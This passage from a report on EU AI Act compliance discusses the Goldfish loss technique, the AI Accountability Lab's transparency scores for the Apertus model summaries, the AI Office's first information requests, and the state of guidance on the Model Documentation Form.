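In an optional field, the developers describe a training technique called *Goldfish loss*. A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training text. With Goldfish loss, the developers exclude one token in 50 on average, so the model is not trained to predict those tokens. This makes it harder for the model to reproduce long passages word for word. On the Model Documentation Form, the technique would fit best under the design of the training process, an entry that downstream providers do not receive.

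Readers have to consult the developers' technical reports for information on architecture, computation and energy. These reports cover much of what the form would contain, but few commercial developers publish this much.

### The AI Accountability Lab's scores

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluates how well providers complete the public summary. Its transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Its usefulness score covers how accessible and easy to understand the information is.

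AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) gave the summary for the first Apertus models the highest scores of any in its initial research. The summary for the next version did much worse, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026):

| | First Apertus | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall transparency | 92.90% (A) | 54.24% (C) |
| Overall usefulness | 97.14% (A+) | 60.99% (C+) |
| Transparency on general information | 74.62% | 75.19% |
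| Transparency on public datasets | 100% | 100% |
| Transparency on crawled data | 100% | 2.35% |

Almost the whole drop came from one answer, in which the developers of Apertus 1.5 ticked "Yes" for the use of crawlers but gave no details about them. AIAL found that the rest of the summary largely met the same standard as before.

The tick may be a mistake, since the developers otherwise describe web data that third parties had already compiled. The template counts such data as publicly available datasets rather than the provider's own crawling. With "No" ticked instead, the score would probably have stayed above 90 percent, because "No" earned full marks in the sections on private and user data. The scores therefore measure how well a provider has completed the template, but they can't fully establish whether its answers are true.

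The scores also don't measure the quality of completed Model Documentation Forms, because a company could write a careful public summary and a careless form, or the reverse. But they show how quickly outsiders can find gaps in a public document. AIAL evaluated the Apertus 1.5 summary 19 days after its last update and listed specific improvements. The same gaps in a confidential form might remain until the AI Office or a customer noticed them.

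Providers are meant to complete the template before they place a model on the market. The public summary for Apertus 1.5 lists its last update as three days after the market date, and it does not show whether an earlier version was ready in time.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal request on 24 August 2026 and called it a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the requests show the office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation, checked whether their models are general-purpose or carry systemic risk, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. He does not report that the office asked for a copy of the documentation.

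The public accounts mostly cover other subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. She did not name the recipients.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. It could identify those developers because anyone can see when a public summary is missing, but it has no similar way to see when a provider has failed to complete its Model Documentation.

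Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society organisations urging the EU to develop the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of computation, which is one of the figures on the form.

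The AI Office may have requested parts of the form without anyone announcing it. The office must keep providers' trade secrets confidential, and providers have little reason to publicise a request. Until the office publishes a decision or a summary of its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether it has asked for the forms or, if it has, whether it found them accurate or deficient.

### Guidance and the Signatory Taskforce

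The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a checklist for providers. No similar publication appears to exist for the Model Documentation Form, although a few pages of guidance could settle how to round an order of magnitude or what to count as training energy.

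Signatories could also agree on such points in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. The European Commission's page on the Code points to the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members but mentions no decisions on documentation.

National authorities have probably made little use of their column so far. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026). Most requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so these authorities have had few investigations that required facts about the underlying model.
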